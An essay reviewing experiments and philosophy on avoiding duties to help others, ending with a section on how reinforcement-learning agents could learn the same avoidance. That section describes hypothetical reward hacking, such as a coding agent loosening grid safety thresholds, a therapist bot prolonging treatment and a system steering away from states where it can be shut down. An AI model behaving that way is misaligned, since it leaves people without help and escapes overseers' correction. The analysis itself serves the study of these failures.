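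In a 2025 experiment, Grossman, Hua and two colleagues moved the decision to look and the choice of payment from one screen to separate screens. Ignorance fell substantially, although it remained the default. In Grossman's earlier work, however, the one-screen and two-screen versions had produced almost identical rates of ignorance. Grossman and Hua also report that small changes in the wording of the question had disproportionately large effects in pilot studies. Time pressure also makes people less likely to look. Hurried people may fall back on their selfish impulses or on the default, so this finding is consistent with both deliberate ignorance and inattention.

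Some experiments don't find the effect. Grossman and Hua list null results from Norway, from donation experiments and from trust games. In the Norwegian experiment by Lind, Nyborg and Pauls, as many as 78 percent of dictators looked. If people stay ignorant mainly because they don't notice the button, it is odd that Norwegians would notice it so much more often than Americans, and if they mainly want an excuse, it is unclear why Norwegians had less use for one. Nobody has tested an explanation for either difference.

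Some people avoid information in order to be generous. Grossman and Hua cite Moradi, and Kandul and Ritov, who found that some participants stayed ignorant of payoffs to commit themselves to cooperating. Similarly, a woman who has decided to lend her sister money might not check her bank balance first, in case the figure changes her mind. She avoids knowledge that could release her from a duty, rather than knowledge that could create one. An experimenter who recorded only whether participants chose to see the payoffs could not distinguish these motives. Grossman and Hua describe the generous kind of ignorance as rare and fragile, so it probably accounts for little of the ignorance in the standard game.

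### Repeating the original experiment

The main comparison in Dana, Weber and Kuang's experiment rested on only 35 dictators, 19 who knew the payoffs and 16 who could avoid knowing them. *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors* (Ahumada, Chen and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 213 participants in Pittsburgh, as part of a graduate course. Each participant made both kinds of decision, and the recipient was a local children's hospital.

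When participants knew that taking an extra dollar for themselves would cost the hospital four, 17 percent took it. When they had the option of not knowing, 55 percent took it. This 38-point difference is close to the 36 points in the original experiment. Ahumada and colleagues also drew 1,000 random samples from their data, each the same size as the original experiment's. The average p-value was 0.08, so an experiment that small could easily have missed a real effect.

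There is strong evidence that hiding the payoffs behind a button makes people less generous, but it does little to show why. Ahumada and colleagues classify people as excuse-seekers if they share when they know the payoffs but take the larger amount when they can stay ignorant. This definition also includes people who take the larger amount only because they overlooked the button.

They then checked whether these people also used other excuses, particularly the risk that a donation will be wasted, which Exley had studied. In Exley's original data, people who were selfish in one task tended to be selfish in the other (a correlation of 0.48), and the link was weaker for generous people (0.29). Excuse-seekers showed no link (−0.02), and they showed none in the Pittsburgh data either. If most ignorance came from a stable tendency to look for excuses, we would expect the same people to use both.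 The result makes more sense if many of the supposed excuse-seekers were simply not paying attention. Ahumada and colleagues suggest another possibility, that people can use only so many excuses in a short time in front of the same experimenter.

Ahumada and colleagues' replication of Exley's experiment weakens the case that people use risk as an excuse not to give. When participants weighed a risky donation against money for themselves, they marked the donation down by 4.7 points, compared with 9.8 in the original. The replication also could not confirm that people become more willing to accept risks to themselves when the alternative is a donation.

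### Paying not to know

A person who pays to stay ignorant does not seem to be lazy or distracted. BPS reports that in some of the studies Vu and her colleagues reviewed, 20 to 40 percent of participants said they would pay to stay ignorant of harm to others. But it costs nothing to say so, and in the Frankfurt experiment, where dictators had to give up 50 cents to stay ignorant, 12 percent did.

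One in five of Exley and Kessler's participants refused free information in answer to a direct question, even though they had nothing to gain from ignorance and no selfish choice to hide. Some of them, it seems, chose carelessly. Careless participants in Frankfurt could likewise have paid for ignorance without wanting it, although the 50-cent charge probably made them stop and think. The payments are therefore good evidence that some people want to avoid knowing, but poor evidence of how many do.

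### Meat and refugees

Outside the laboratory, people miss most of the information around them, so a single unread article doesn't show whether someone avoided it. Researchers have therefore looked for signs that people miss more information on some subjects than on others.

*Willful Ignorance* (Lusk, 2017) describes a survey of 1,000 people in Oklahoma that Lusk conducted with Bell and Norwood. About a third admitted being willfully ignorant about how farmers produce pork, and a third chose to look at a blank screen instead of a picture of how pregnant hogs are housed. Inattention probably doesn't explain why people chose the blank screen. Some may just dislike unpleasant pictures, but the survey found that avoiding guilt was also a motive.

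*Unpalatable truths* reports experiments in Britain and the United States in which people who were more committed to eating meat were quicker to close pop-ups about the minds of animals raised for food. They treated information about the minds of companion animals in largely the same way as less committed people did. Boredom with pop-ups alone should not produce this difference, because closing one kind sooner requires noticing its subject.

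In *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior*, Epperson and Gerster (2026) found that willful ignorance about farming practices increased consumption of meat from intensive farming, both in a laboratory experiment and in university canteens. People who preferred to avoid free evidence about farming responded especially strongly when they received it.

This is hard to explain if those people were indifferent to animals, and it fits the excuse account. But people who avoid evidence about farming have probably seen less of it than others, and may have been more affected because it was new to them. Comparing avoiders with others who knew equally little beforehand would show whether this is the reason.

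The avoiders' response disappeared within two weeks. They presumably still remembered how farmers keep the animals, so the knowledge itself was probably not what had changed their meals. The evidence may have caused a feeling that passed, or held their attention until other things did. If knowing creates a duty to help, they still had that duty but no longer acted on it. Epperson and Gerster conclude that organisations and governments will find it difficult to deal with willful ignorance by supplying information.

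In 2015, far more asylum seekers than expected arrived in Sweden, and the authorities distributed them among municipalities. In *Do People Avoid Morally Relevant Information?*, Freddi (2021) combined official figures on where they went with data on clicks on a Swedish newspaper's website. People in municipalities that received more refugees relative to their population read fewer articles about asylum seekers. The decrease was 36 percent larger for articles likely to arouse compassion than for other articles about asylum seekers.

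Because residents did not choose how many refugees came to their municipality, the difference probably reflects the arrivals and not some older difference between places. General inattention cannot explain why people are less attentive to stories about refugees, especially the most moving ones, where more refugees live. Freddi explains in *Immigration and media consumption* that a generous policy can mean donations, voluntary work or higher taxes for residents, so they may prefer not to read what would persuade them to support one.

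The clicks are also consistent with other motives. Freddi (2020) assumes that having more refugees nearby both makes the moral question more pressing and directly affects people's own interests. Residents who had come to resent the newcomers would also have skipped sympathetic articles, even if they felt no duty to help. Others may have seen enough in their own streets to lose interest in reading about the refugees. The records group clicks by municipality, so they don't show which residents stopped reading or why.

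### How much each account can claim

Exley and Kessler's third study includes each of their changes in turn, so it allows a rough estimate of how much of the ignorance in the hidden-information game is deliberate and how much is inattention.

| Version of the game | Did not look | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 65% | |
| Dictator decides for two strangers | 52% | 13 points |
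| The two strangers' interests no longer conflict | 45% | 7 points |
| Dictator must first say whether she wants to look | 20% | 25 points |

On these figures, a fifth of the ignorance (13 of 65 points) depends on the dictator's own money being at stake. Exley and Kessler attribute this part to image. However, the norm account predicts the same difference, since looking can cost a dictator a dollar only when the money is her own. Someone who dreads the guilt of refusing would also behave the same way. The excuse, norm and pressure accounts could therefore each explain some or all of this part, which ranges from 14 to 34 percent of the ignorance across the six studies.

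A further tenth (7 points) comes from not wanting to choose between two people or not wanting bad news. The pressure account can explain some of this, since a choice that will disappoint somebody is unpleasant even for a person who earns nothing from it. Nearly two fifths (25 points) disappears when the dictator has to answer a direct question, and most of this is due to inattention, confusion and laziness. The remaining 20 points, almost a third, come from people who decline free information for no reason the experiment can identify. Careless clicking would explain these if two in five participants answered the question at random.

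How much ignorance counts as deliberate depends on whether we first remove the motive for an excuse or the default of not finding out. In the fifth study, the direct question alone reduced ignorance from 65 to 21 percent while the dictator's own money was still at stake. That is about the same rate as among people with nothing to hide, so if we remove the default first, the desire for an excuse explains almost none of the ignorance that remains. The motive and the default may work together, since a person can want an excuse but take it only when she gets it by doing nothing.

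We can be fairly confident that some of the ignorance in this game is deliberate, because all six studies found this, and that the deliberate share is less than half. Any exact figure is much less certain. Exley and Kessler warn against relying on the precise percentages in a single paper, and their highest estimate comes from the only study done in a laboratory with students, as most earlier experiments were. No study has used the same control for meat or refugees, where people's selective avoidance suggests the deliberate share could be larger.

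Inattention also explains little about why people avoid being asked to give. A player in a dictator game who gives up a dollar to leave has read the offer and accepted it, and a shopper who walks an extra 70 feet to another door has seen the woman ringing a bell for donations.

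## Whether arranging never to owe help is wrong

Whether duty avoidance is wrong depends largely on what creates a duty to help, and philosophers disagree about that. Four cases bring out the differences:

- A shopper changes doors because a charity collector is standing at the nearest one.
- A donor avoids street collectors but gives more to other charities than she would have given to them.
- A walker knows that children often fall into a certain pond, and takes another path so that she will never have to pull one out.
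- The master of a cargo ship steers clear of waters where boats often get into trouble, so that nobody will call on him for help.

### Duties that wait for a trigger

The simplest defence of all four people is that nobody is bound by a conditional duty until its condition is met. The duty to keep promises, for example, doesn't require anyone to make them, and a man who doesn't want the duty of looking after a dog may decide not to get one. By the same reasoning, people may arrange never to be asked for help. Satisfying a rule only because its condition is never met is called vacuous compliance, and on this view there is nothing wrong with it.

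But the man's decision removes the reason for the duty, since it leaves no dog without a walk. The shopper who changes doors removes only the duty's trigger, because the people whom the charity would have fed are still hungry. Similarly, a witness who hides from the official delivering her summons has not disobeyed it, but the court still lacks her evidence.

A defender can reply that the shopper leaves the hungry no worse off than if she had shopped in another town, which she was free to do. The defender can then ask why it would be wrong for her to stay away on purpose if it is not wrong for her to be absent by chance.

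*More Drowning Children*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, takes up this question with a story about a cabin. Every hour, a river carries a drowning child past it from a vast city upstream. The owner would like to holiday there, but he thinks he would then be to blame for every child he failed to save. For $525, a man with a truck will move the cabin out of earshot, to a place where nobody blames the residents for the children in the river. The same $525 would cure a distant acquaintance's niece of a rare disease. In another version, a planned dam will send the children through a homeowner's garden. A lobbyist who owes him a favour can either get the river redirected or persuade the city to hire a part-time lifeguard, who would save half of the children.

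Moving the cabin or the river saves nobody. Alexander is criticizing what the blogger Jaibot called the "Copenhagen interpretation of ethics", the idea that a person becomes responsible for a problem by "touching" it. He thinks this idea explains a good deal about how people judge one another but is a terrible guide to action, because someone who followed it would be trying to look good no matter how many people died as a result.

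The story is most convincing as an objection to avoidance that uses up something valuable. The cabin owner could have spent his money on the niece, and the dictators who paid a dollar to leave the game wasted money in the same way. The shopper's detour takes only a few seconds, which the charity could not have used. To object to a detour like hers, we need to show that she already owed something when she was in the car park.

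### Whether need is enough

In his 1972 essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, the philosopher Peter Singer argued that if we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, someone who passes a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, even though it will muddy his clothes. Singer thought it made no moral difference whether the person in need was nearby or 10,000 miles away, or whether we were the only ones who could help or among millions who could.

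If he is right, encounters don't create duties to help. The collector only reminds the shopper of a duty she had before she arrived and will still have when she gets home, so using another door spares her only the reminder. She can't avoid the duty, but trying to avoid it is not especially wrong. A shopper who uses another door and keeps her money does no worse than one who refuses the collector in person, or one who never comes near the store and gives nothing.

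On this view, the walker can be faulted for failing to save children, not for her motive. Suppose a child falls in on one of every thousand of her walks and nobody else would be there to help. By walking past the pond every day, she would save about one child every three years with almost no sacrifice. She ought to take that path unless she can do more good another way, such as by getting the town to put up a fence. The same is true of anyone else who could pass the pond as easily, including people who have never thought of avoiding it.

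Other philosophers think that being close to someone in need does matter. Kamm (2004), in *The new problem of distance in morality*, argues that the debate has considered only how far a potential helper is from the stranger in need, although she can also be near or far from other things. She might, for example, be standing beside a failing dam that threatens people many miles downstream. If being near the dam matters, she could have a special duty to people she will never meet.

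In an earlier article, Kamm warns against using a single pair of examples to decide whether distance matters. Distance could make no difference in one case and still matter in others. The pond case also differs from a famine in more than distance. We can see the child, which may affect us more than her being close, and she has had an accident, whereas people in a famine may lack things that justice already entitles them to.

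Alexander describes two cases in which distance seems not to matter. In one, a surgeon is operating on a patient in China through a remote-controlled robot when a student in the patient's room begins to choke, and only the robot can save him. In the other, a New Yorker standing at a video link to Dublin at 3 a.m. could talk a stranger through saving a choking friend. Both should obviously help. These cases suggest some kind of contact matters more than distance. If so, avoiding the duty becomes easier, because the surgeon could escape it by switching off his camera.

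Kamm's book *Intricate Ethics* offers a reason why nearness might matter. Morality lets people give their own interests more weight than those of strangers, and those who use this permission take on a duty in return to look after what is associated with them, including the area around them. The walker can't escape this duty altogether by changing her path, because there will be an area around her wherever she goes. She could still choose to spend her time in places where little goes wrong.

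Fiona Woollard holds that a person who is personally involved in an emergency must make substantial sacrifices that she would not otherwise have to make, and that being physically close is one way to be involved. In *Rescue and personal involvement*, Pummer and Crisp (2019) reply that her examples also differ in other ways that could explain our reactions. If Woollard is right, people have most to gain from avoiding involvement when helping would require a large sacrifice. Some philosophers go further and say that the duty of rescue arises only when rescuer and victim meet. On their account, the walker owes no child a rescue when she chooses her path.

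Even so, a theory on which encounters create duties does not settle whether we may avoid the encounters. Parents owe their children a great deal, and people may still choose not to have any, whereas the witness may not hide from her summons. We need a further reason to decide whether the walker is more like someone who chooses not to have children or a witness who hides.

### Kant on sickrooms and prisons

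In the *Doctrine of Virtue* (1797), Immanuel Kant wrote that people have a duty to seek out the places where the very poor are found, and "not to shun sickrooms or debtors' prisons". This duty applies even before they have met anyone in need.

Kant's objection to avoiding people who are suffering rests on a duty he calls *Teilnehmung*, usually translated as "sympathy". Fahmy (2009) argues in *Active Sympathetic Participation* that this translation is misleading. Kant denied that we have a duty to feel sad when others are sad, because such feelings spread by themselves, like warmth or a contagious disease. The duty is to take an active part in what happens to other people. Compassionate feelings help us do this well, so we have an indirect duty to cultivate them, which we cannot do if we keep away from people who are suffering.

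In the sentence about sickrooms, Kant therefore condemns staying away to avoid painful feelings that one may be unable to resist. The sentence does not mention people who stay away to escape a duty. Kant's target is closer to the soft-hearted shopper whom Andreoni and colleagues describe, who expects to give in to her sympathy.

Kant would not tell the shopper to give every time she feels a pang. Fahmy points out that he distinguished sensitivity, the strength to let a feeling in or keep it out, from sentimentality, the weakness of people whose sympathy others can manipulate at will. Someone with cultivated feelings can notice that a clever lawyer is making them feel sorry for a drunk driver and decide not to go along with it. Kant and the shopper agree that sympathy needs governing, but she governs it by avoiding whatever arouses it. On Fahmy's reading, Kant thinks people have to expose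 themselves to other people's joys and sorrows and learn to judge their own reactions.

Fahmy's reading partly answers the complaint that Kant's duty treats sick people as a means of improving the visitor's character. On this reading, the direct duty is to take part in other people's lives, and a person who visits the sick is already doing that. A bigger difficulty is that Kant does not say how often we must go. His duty counts against arranging one's life to keep suffering out of sight, but a single detour does not break it. It also does not clearly apply to avoiding a collector, who is not usually poor or sick herself.

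### Acting in order to escape

Many people would say that the walker's reason makes her detour wrong. If she had taken the other path because it was shorter, they would not blame her.

Licon (2025), in *You Oughta Know*, makes this kind of argument about knowledge. He considers people who suspect that something they do is wrong and correctly believe that they would stop if they learned more. One example is Winston, who likes meat. He throws away leaflets about the ethics of eating it and hides at mealtimes from an acquaintance who has become vegan, because he expects to be convinced. Licon argues that such a person has a duty to acquire the knowledge if he can and is aware that it would be enough to make him act as morality requires. Anyone who avoids a fact strategically will meet both conditions, since he must have some idea of what he is avoiding and where he might come across it. Licon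 makes an exception when a weightier duty counts against finding out, for example because acting on the knowledge would cause more suffering than it prevented.

Licon distinguishes this from ordinary culpable ignorance. In an example from the philosopher Holly Smith, a doctor blinds a patient with too much oxygen because he has not read the issue of his medical journal that warned against it. The doctor needed the knowledge to avoid doing harm by mistake, whereas Winston already suspects that he should give up meat and needs the knowledge to motivate him.

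Licon's argument depends on Winston acting wrongly whether or not he reads the leaflets. If a duty binds only people who know of a need, as subjective compliers believe, someone who does not know of it is doing nothing wrong that the knowledge could correct. The argument therefore cannot show that it is wrong to avoid duties of that sort. Licon uses people who avoid panhandlers and charity Santas to illustrate how a mere suspicion can help someone stay ignorant while keeping plausible deniability. In a similar example, he says that a vague suspicion is too weak to make a person culpable.

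Licon's second condition also has an awkward result. A man who would read the leaflet and order a steak anyway has no duty to read it, because reading it would not change what he does. The duty falls only on people conscientious enough to act on the facts. Licon could answer that the indifferent man is no better off morally, since he still does wrong by eating the steak.

Ignorance may excuse a person less if they suspected the truth. *Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo 2025) builds a logic around the philosopher Rik Peels's account, which says that ignorance of a fact fully excuses only a person who does not regard it as a possibility. A father who unsuspectingly gives his daughter a chocolate bar that a stranger has poisoned is blameless. If he has heard that someone is poisoning chocolate in the neighbourhood and sees that the bar is open, he is partly to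 blame, though less than if he had known. A dictator who has read that there is an even chance of hurting the recipient is like the father who heard the news. The third parties who punished ignorant dictators more leniently in the experiment by Bartling and his co-authors seem to have taken a similar view.

None of this explains how a person's purpose in taking a detour can make it wrong. Suppose two women take the same side street, one to avoid a beggar and the other to save time. The beggar gets nothing from either. If the second woman has not wronged him, it is hard to see how the first has.

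One answer is that her purpose affects what we should think of her, but not whether she may take the side street. Hartford's *Fellow Strangers* draws a similar distinction about distance. It suggests that distance may affect how much we blame someone for not helping, and what this reveals about her concern for others, even if it does not affect what she may do. *Wholehearted choices and "morality as taxes"*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describes the attitude that may be at fault. A man who regards morality as a kind of tax is walking by a river. He is glad that he could not see clearly what was happening in the water, because if he had seen someone drowning he would have had to give up his walk. He might well have gone in if he had seen, so he need never violate a duty to help, but the drowning man matters to him only as a possible interruption.

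Some people who avoid an encounter are not trying to avoid the duty to help. We can tell by asking whether they would help if they could do so without the encounter. A walker who dreads the sight of a drowning child, but gives money towards a fence, wants the children to live. If she takes the other path and also refuses to contribute to the fence, she is avoiding the duty. In Alexander's story about the dam, a neighbour calls the homeowner a monster for saving only one child a day, then refuses to pay a fifth of the cost of a lifeguard. The neighbour has never failed to rescue anyone, because the river does not run past his house, but he is clearly the worse person of the two.

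The table applies the four views to the three cases on land.

| | Duties wait for triggers | Kant | Need alone counts | Escaping is the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper changes doors | Permitted | Wrong only as part of a habit of keeping away from people in need | Makes no difference to what she owes | A fault if she is dodging a gift that she thinks she ought to make |
| Donor avoids collectors, gives more elsewhere | Permitted | Permitted, if she does not lose touch with people in need | Right, if her gifts do at least as much good | No fault |
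| Walker avoids the pond | Permitted | Wrong if she stays away to spare her feelings | Wrong if she could easily save lives by passing it | Wrong if she stays away so as not to have to rescue anyone |

The donor does well on every view, provided that she is avoiding collectors and not people in immediate danger. Igneski's dissertation *Rescue and the Duty to Aid* (2001) argues for a perfect duty to rescue and an imperfect duty to help the needy. An imperfect duty leaves people some choice about whom to help and when, so a donor can choose another charity over the one at the door, but having given generously last week does not excuse her from rescuing a child drowning in a pond. In *The Rules of Rescue* (2023), Theron Pummer treats giving to distant strangers as much more like rescue. He argues that even when a person may give nothing, it is often wrong for her to help less when she could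 help more. On his view, a donor who passes a collector to support a more effective charity may be doing what she should.

### A ship that keeps its distance

The ship's master differs from the other three because the law spells out his duty. The SOLAS Convention, the main treaty on safety at sea, requires a master who can help to go at full speed to people in distress once he receives information about them from any source. If he does not go, he must record his reason in the ship's log. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires states to impose a similar duty on masters, to the extent that they can help without serious danger to their ships or the people on board.

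Both treaties make this duty conditional, and for people out of sight it depends on the master learning that they are in distress. He breaks the rule if he hears a distress call and turns away, but not if he never hears one. SOLAS requires ships to keep a continuous radio watch, which rules out the easiest way of avoiding calls, but it does not require them to sail where people are likely to need help. The master in the example therefore complies with the law as long as he keeps his radio on and knows of no particular vessel in trouble, because the duty to help never arises.

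Masters have had strong reasons to avoid such calls. After 1975, hundreds of thousands of people fled Vietnam by boat, and many merchant ships passed them by. From 1979, a group of countries promised through the UN refugee agency to resettle people rescued by merchant ships, so that masters would not be left with passengers no port would accept. In 2001, the Norwegian freighter *Tampa* rescued more than 430 people, and Australia refused to let it land them. Since 2006, SOLAS has required governments to cooperate so that masters who rescue people can resume their voyages with little further delay. Yet in 2020 the Danish tanker *Maersk Etienne* waited more than five weeks off Malta with 27 rescued people on board.

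These cases show how a rescue can burden a ship, and the Vietnamese case shows masters refusing to help people they could see. It is much harder to establish how many masters plan their routes to avoid being called. A master who stays out of range has no refusal to record, so his log looks the same as that of a master whose business took him elsewhere.

An article in The Philosophers' Magazine bases the sailor's duty on fairness. Sailors are safer because other sailors help those in danger. Even a sailor who has never needed rescue benefits from this practice, so he owes it his fair share. A master who keeps away from dangerous waters so that he won't be called, while relying on others to answer his own calls, is freeloading.

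This also helps explain how purpose can make avoidance wrong. A master whose trade never takes him near those waters has not cheated anyone, because no share of the work fell to him. The other master would have had a share and has arranged to leave it to somebody else. The same reasoning may apply to the shopper, since the article describes food banks as a safety net that benefits even people who never use them. It does not extend easily to helping people in distant countries, because the shopper does not rely on their help.

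### How much helping may demand

If need alone creates the duty, the owner of the cabin should be pulling children out of the river 24 times a day. Few people believe this, and a duty that depends on encounters is attractive partly because it usually requires much less. But it requires a great deal of anyone who happens to live by the river and almost nothing of everyone else, which gives the owner a reason to move.

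Alexander tests our sense of these limits with a man who has to live in the cabin for a few months while builders replace his own house. He saves one child a day and lets the rest go by. Five years later, back home, he sees a single child drowning in the local river, and a rescue would cost him ten times as much as any of the earlier ones. Alexander thinks most people would excuse him for not rescuing the 37th child at the cabin but not for ignoring this one. Neither contact nor the cost of the individual rescue can explain the difference, because he came across both children in the same way and the later rescue would cost him more.

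Alexander's explanation is that the first rescue brings a person much more satisfaction and praise than the 37th, so refusing it seems to show a complete lack of moral sense. He rejects the simpler explanation that constant rescues would ruin the man's life, because demanding 37 rescues a day would seem harsh even if they took only a few hours. But rescuing children for a few hours every day is a heavy burden, so his argument does not rule out the simpler explanation.

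Alexander works out what people owe by borrowing the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an agreement made by people who do not yet know who they will be. He argues that they would all promise a modest contribution to a common fund for people in terrible situations and appoint whoever was nearest to act in emergencies, ideally paying that person from the fund. Being nearest would matter because it determines who can act in time, not because a nearby child deserves more. No such fund exists. He concludes that contributing as if it did is virtuous but not obligatory, and that living beside the river makes a person's duties neither greater nor smaller.

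Under an arrangement like this, people would have little reason to avoid duties, because the burden of helping would not fall on whoever happened to be there. The promises to resettle Vietnamese refugees similarly relieved the ship of part of the burden. Where nobody shares the burden, an avoider can be justified in complaining that it is unfair. That complaint is not justified for the walker at the pond, who would have to rescue a child only once every few years.

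### What experiments can contribute

No experiment can establish whether a hungry person has a claim to help from a shopper who has not met him. Even if everyone blamed her for changing doors, they might all be following the Copenhagen interpretation of ethics. But several of these arguments depend on facts that researchers can check.

Licon's duty to find out applies only to people who are aware that the knowledge would change what they do, so it does not apply to someone who missed the button in the hidden-information game. Since less than half of the ignorance in that game seems to be deliberate, the duty would probably apply to only a minority of the people who do not look. A duty not to avoid requests, limited in the same way, would not apply to many of the Boston shoppers if Andreoni and colleagues are right that most of those who avoided the collector would have refused her.

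Kant's advice assumes that people become better at responding to suffering by spending time near it. The short-lived response of the diners in Epperson and Gerster's study suggests that a single exposure has little lasting effect. Kant was recommending a lasting practice, though, so a fairer test would randomly assign volunteers either to visit a hospital ward every week for a year or to wait, and then compare the two groups.

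Researchers could also find out how many avoiders are escaping the duty to give and how many are escaping only the encounter with the collector. They could repeat the supermarket experiment with an unattended collection box at the door that avoiders use. Shoppers who avoided the collector but put money in the box would have been escaping only the encounter. If hardly any of them gave, researchers would have to check whether the others had already given elsewhere before concluding that they were avoiding the duty.

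## How training could teach an AI agent to avoid duties

On the accounts given so far, people avoid duties because of something they want, dread or believe. An AI agent could learn to avoid duties without wanting, dreading or believing anything. If its developers penalise it for ignoring people in need, and helping them takes time it could have spent earning reward, it can get more reward by staying away from such people.

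Many agents learn by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually comes to prefer the actions that lead to the highest total reward. Developers decide what earns reward, but the agent may find ways of earning it that they did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter, so it could hide things under tables.

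### A detour that pays

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 10 for each delivery and can take either of two roads. On Road A, it meets a person in need on three trips out of ten. Stopping to help takes time, which reduces the reward by 4, and passing by brings a penalty of 20. Road B is longer, which reduces the reward by 1, but the robot never meets anyone there.

On Road A the robot does best to help, since 4 is less than 20. Its average earnings are 10 − 0.3 × 4 = 8.8. On Road B they are 10 − 1 = 9, so it learns to take Road B. As long as helping costs less than the penalty, the detour pays whenever

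d < p × c

where d is the extra cost of the detour, p is the chance of meeting someone in need and c is the cost of helping. Here 1 is less than 1.2. If the robot met people on fewer than a quarter of its trips, it would go back to Road A.

A robot that takes Road B never breaks the rule against passing people by, but the people on Road A get no help from it. Raising the penalty from 20 to 2,000 would not bring the robot back to Road A, because a robot that helps never incurs the penalty. Removing the penalty would bring it back, but it would then pass everyone by and earn the full reward of 10.

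This result is derived from assumed rewards, and it assumes the robot already knows what each road is worth. In practice the robot has to learn this, and many training methods judge an action by how well the agent currently does after taking it. Suppose the detour reduces the reward by 2, so that Road B is worth 8 and a robot that always helps should prefer Road A. A half-trained robot that still passes by half the people it meets would earn only 10 − 0.3 × 12 = 6.4 on Road A. It would earn more on Road B, but if it stopped trying Road A it would never learn to help. Here a heavier penalty does matter, because it lowers Road A's value even further for a robot that is still making mistakes.

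A software agent can similarly avoid a duty by changing the condition that triggers it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when sensor readings cross a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. The grid still shuts down whenever a reading crosses a threshold, but this now happens less often. Developers can usually change a reward to rule out a failure once they have identified it, but an avoided duty is hard to identify because the agent's records contain no refusal.

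### Changing the rewards

One way to get the robot to choose Road A again is to reward it for helping. With a bonus of 6 for each act of help, it gains 2 whenever it meets someone in need, so the expected reward for Road A is 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 10.6. But a robot that could ensure there was always an emergency, for instance by knocking people over, would get 12.

An agent rewarded for helping can also gain by never finishing the job. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI therapist that treats patients with obsessive compulsive disorder and earns reward whenever a patient briefly resists a compulsion. A cured patient would bring no more of these rewards, so the therapist might keep prompting short periods of restraint without ever building up to the longer ones the patient needs.

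A smaller bonus works better. Any bonus between about 0.67 and 4 makes Road A worth more than Road B while leaving the robot slightly worse off for each emergency. With a bonus of 3, for example, Road A is worth 9.7, or 9 if an emergency is certain. But the developers have to know how much reward the robot loses by helping. If it loses only 2 before the bonus of 3, it gains by causing an emergency. If it loses 8, Road A is worth 8.5 and the robot detours again.

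Developers could instead give the robot extra reward exactly equal to what it loses by each act of help. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) presents ways to make rewards depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to make the event more or less likely. With exact compensation, Road A is worth 10 however many people need help, so the robot has no reason to cause emergencies or to prevent them.

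This balance is fragile, as Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed for a duty to shut down. In his model, an AI system always obeys a shutdown instruction, but people can give the instruction only when the system is in certain states. A system with a faulty reward function avoids those states, and so avoids the duty. If its designers offer a large reward for shutting down, it shuts down even when nothing is wrong with it. If the reward for shutting down exactly equals what it would have received by continuing, it avoids those states when that slightly increases its total reward, but not when that slightly reduces it.

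By the same reasoning, a fully compensated robot takes Road A only because it is shorter. If Road B were a few metres shorter, the robot would take that instead. It would not be avoiding a duty, but the people on Road A would still get no help.

Training could instead subtract 20 from the robot's reward for every person on Road A who goes without help, whether or not the robot was there. Road B is then worth 9 − 0.3 × 20 = 3, so the robot takes Road A and helps. This penalty reflects Singer's view that need alone creates the duty.

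| Reward scheme | Road A, helping | Road B | Road A if the robot makes emergencies certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for passing by | 8.8 | 9 | 6 |
| Same, with a bonus of 6 for helping | 10.6 | 9 | 12 |
| Same, with a bonus of 4 (exact compensation) | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Charge for all unmet need | 8.8 | 3 | 6 |

In a simulation, developers can penalize the robot for unmet need because they decide where to put the people. On a real street, they would have to know about people whom neither they nor the robot had seen. The penalty also gives the robot a reason to control what happens on the road. If it could close Road A to pedestrians, it would earn 10. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) showed that some penalties meant to stop agents from disrupting their surroundings similarly give an agent a reason to prevent any irreversible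 change, including changes made by others.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) addresses such interference by comparing the outcome with that of a default, such as the agent doing nothing. That would not work on the two roads. If the robot had done nothing, the people on Road A would still have gone without help, so it would get no penalty for failing to help them, and the detour would again earn more reward.

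Another approach is to have the agent ignore the future cost of obligations when it plans. The agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) do this, and switch to fulfilling an obligation once something triggers it. A robot built this way would value Road A at 10 and Road B at 9, set out along Road A and help anyone it met who needed it. However, it would not prepare to help, for example by packing a first-aid kit, because it plans as if nobody will need help.

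### Rules that hold because nothing happens

Developers can also write rules for an agent in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. The rule "whenever a request occurs, a response follows" becomes

G(request → F response)

where G means "at every moment", F means "then or at some later moment" and the arrow means "if … then". An agent can comply with this rule vacuously, because a run in which nobody makes a request satisfies it.

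Engineers who check hardware and software designs have known for decades that a rule of the form "if A, then B" can be satisfied because A never happens. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) traces this problem to 1994 work by Beatty and Bryant, who called it "antecedent failure". It also arises in programs that automatically build a system from a rule of the form "if the surroundings behave as assumed, guarantee this result". Such a program can satisfy the rule by building a system that makes the assumption false. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) reports that existing tools regularly did this, and gives a method that prevents it. The tools did so even though they only had to satisfy the rule, not maximise a reward or save resources.

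Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, looked for vacuous compliance in policies learned by reinforcement learning. In one of his experiments, an agent has to cross a small grid to a goal without falling into a hole, and if it steps on a certain square, it must later visit another. One eight-move route crosses both squares, and another of the same length crosses neither. Both satisfy the rule, so an ordinary test would give them the same score.

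Bacchiani tells them apart by asking whether a successful run would still satisfy the rule if the second square were impossible to reach. If it would, the requirement to visit that square played no part in the run. He defines a policy's vacuity as the share of its successful runs in which the requirement played no part, so vacuity is 0 if the requirement always mattered and 1 if it never did.

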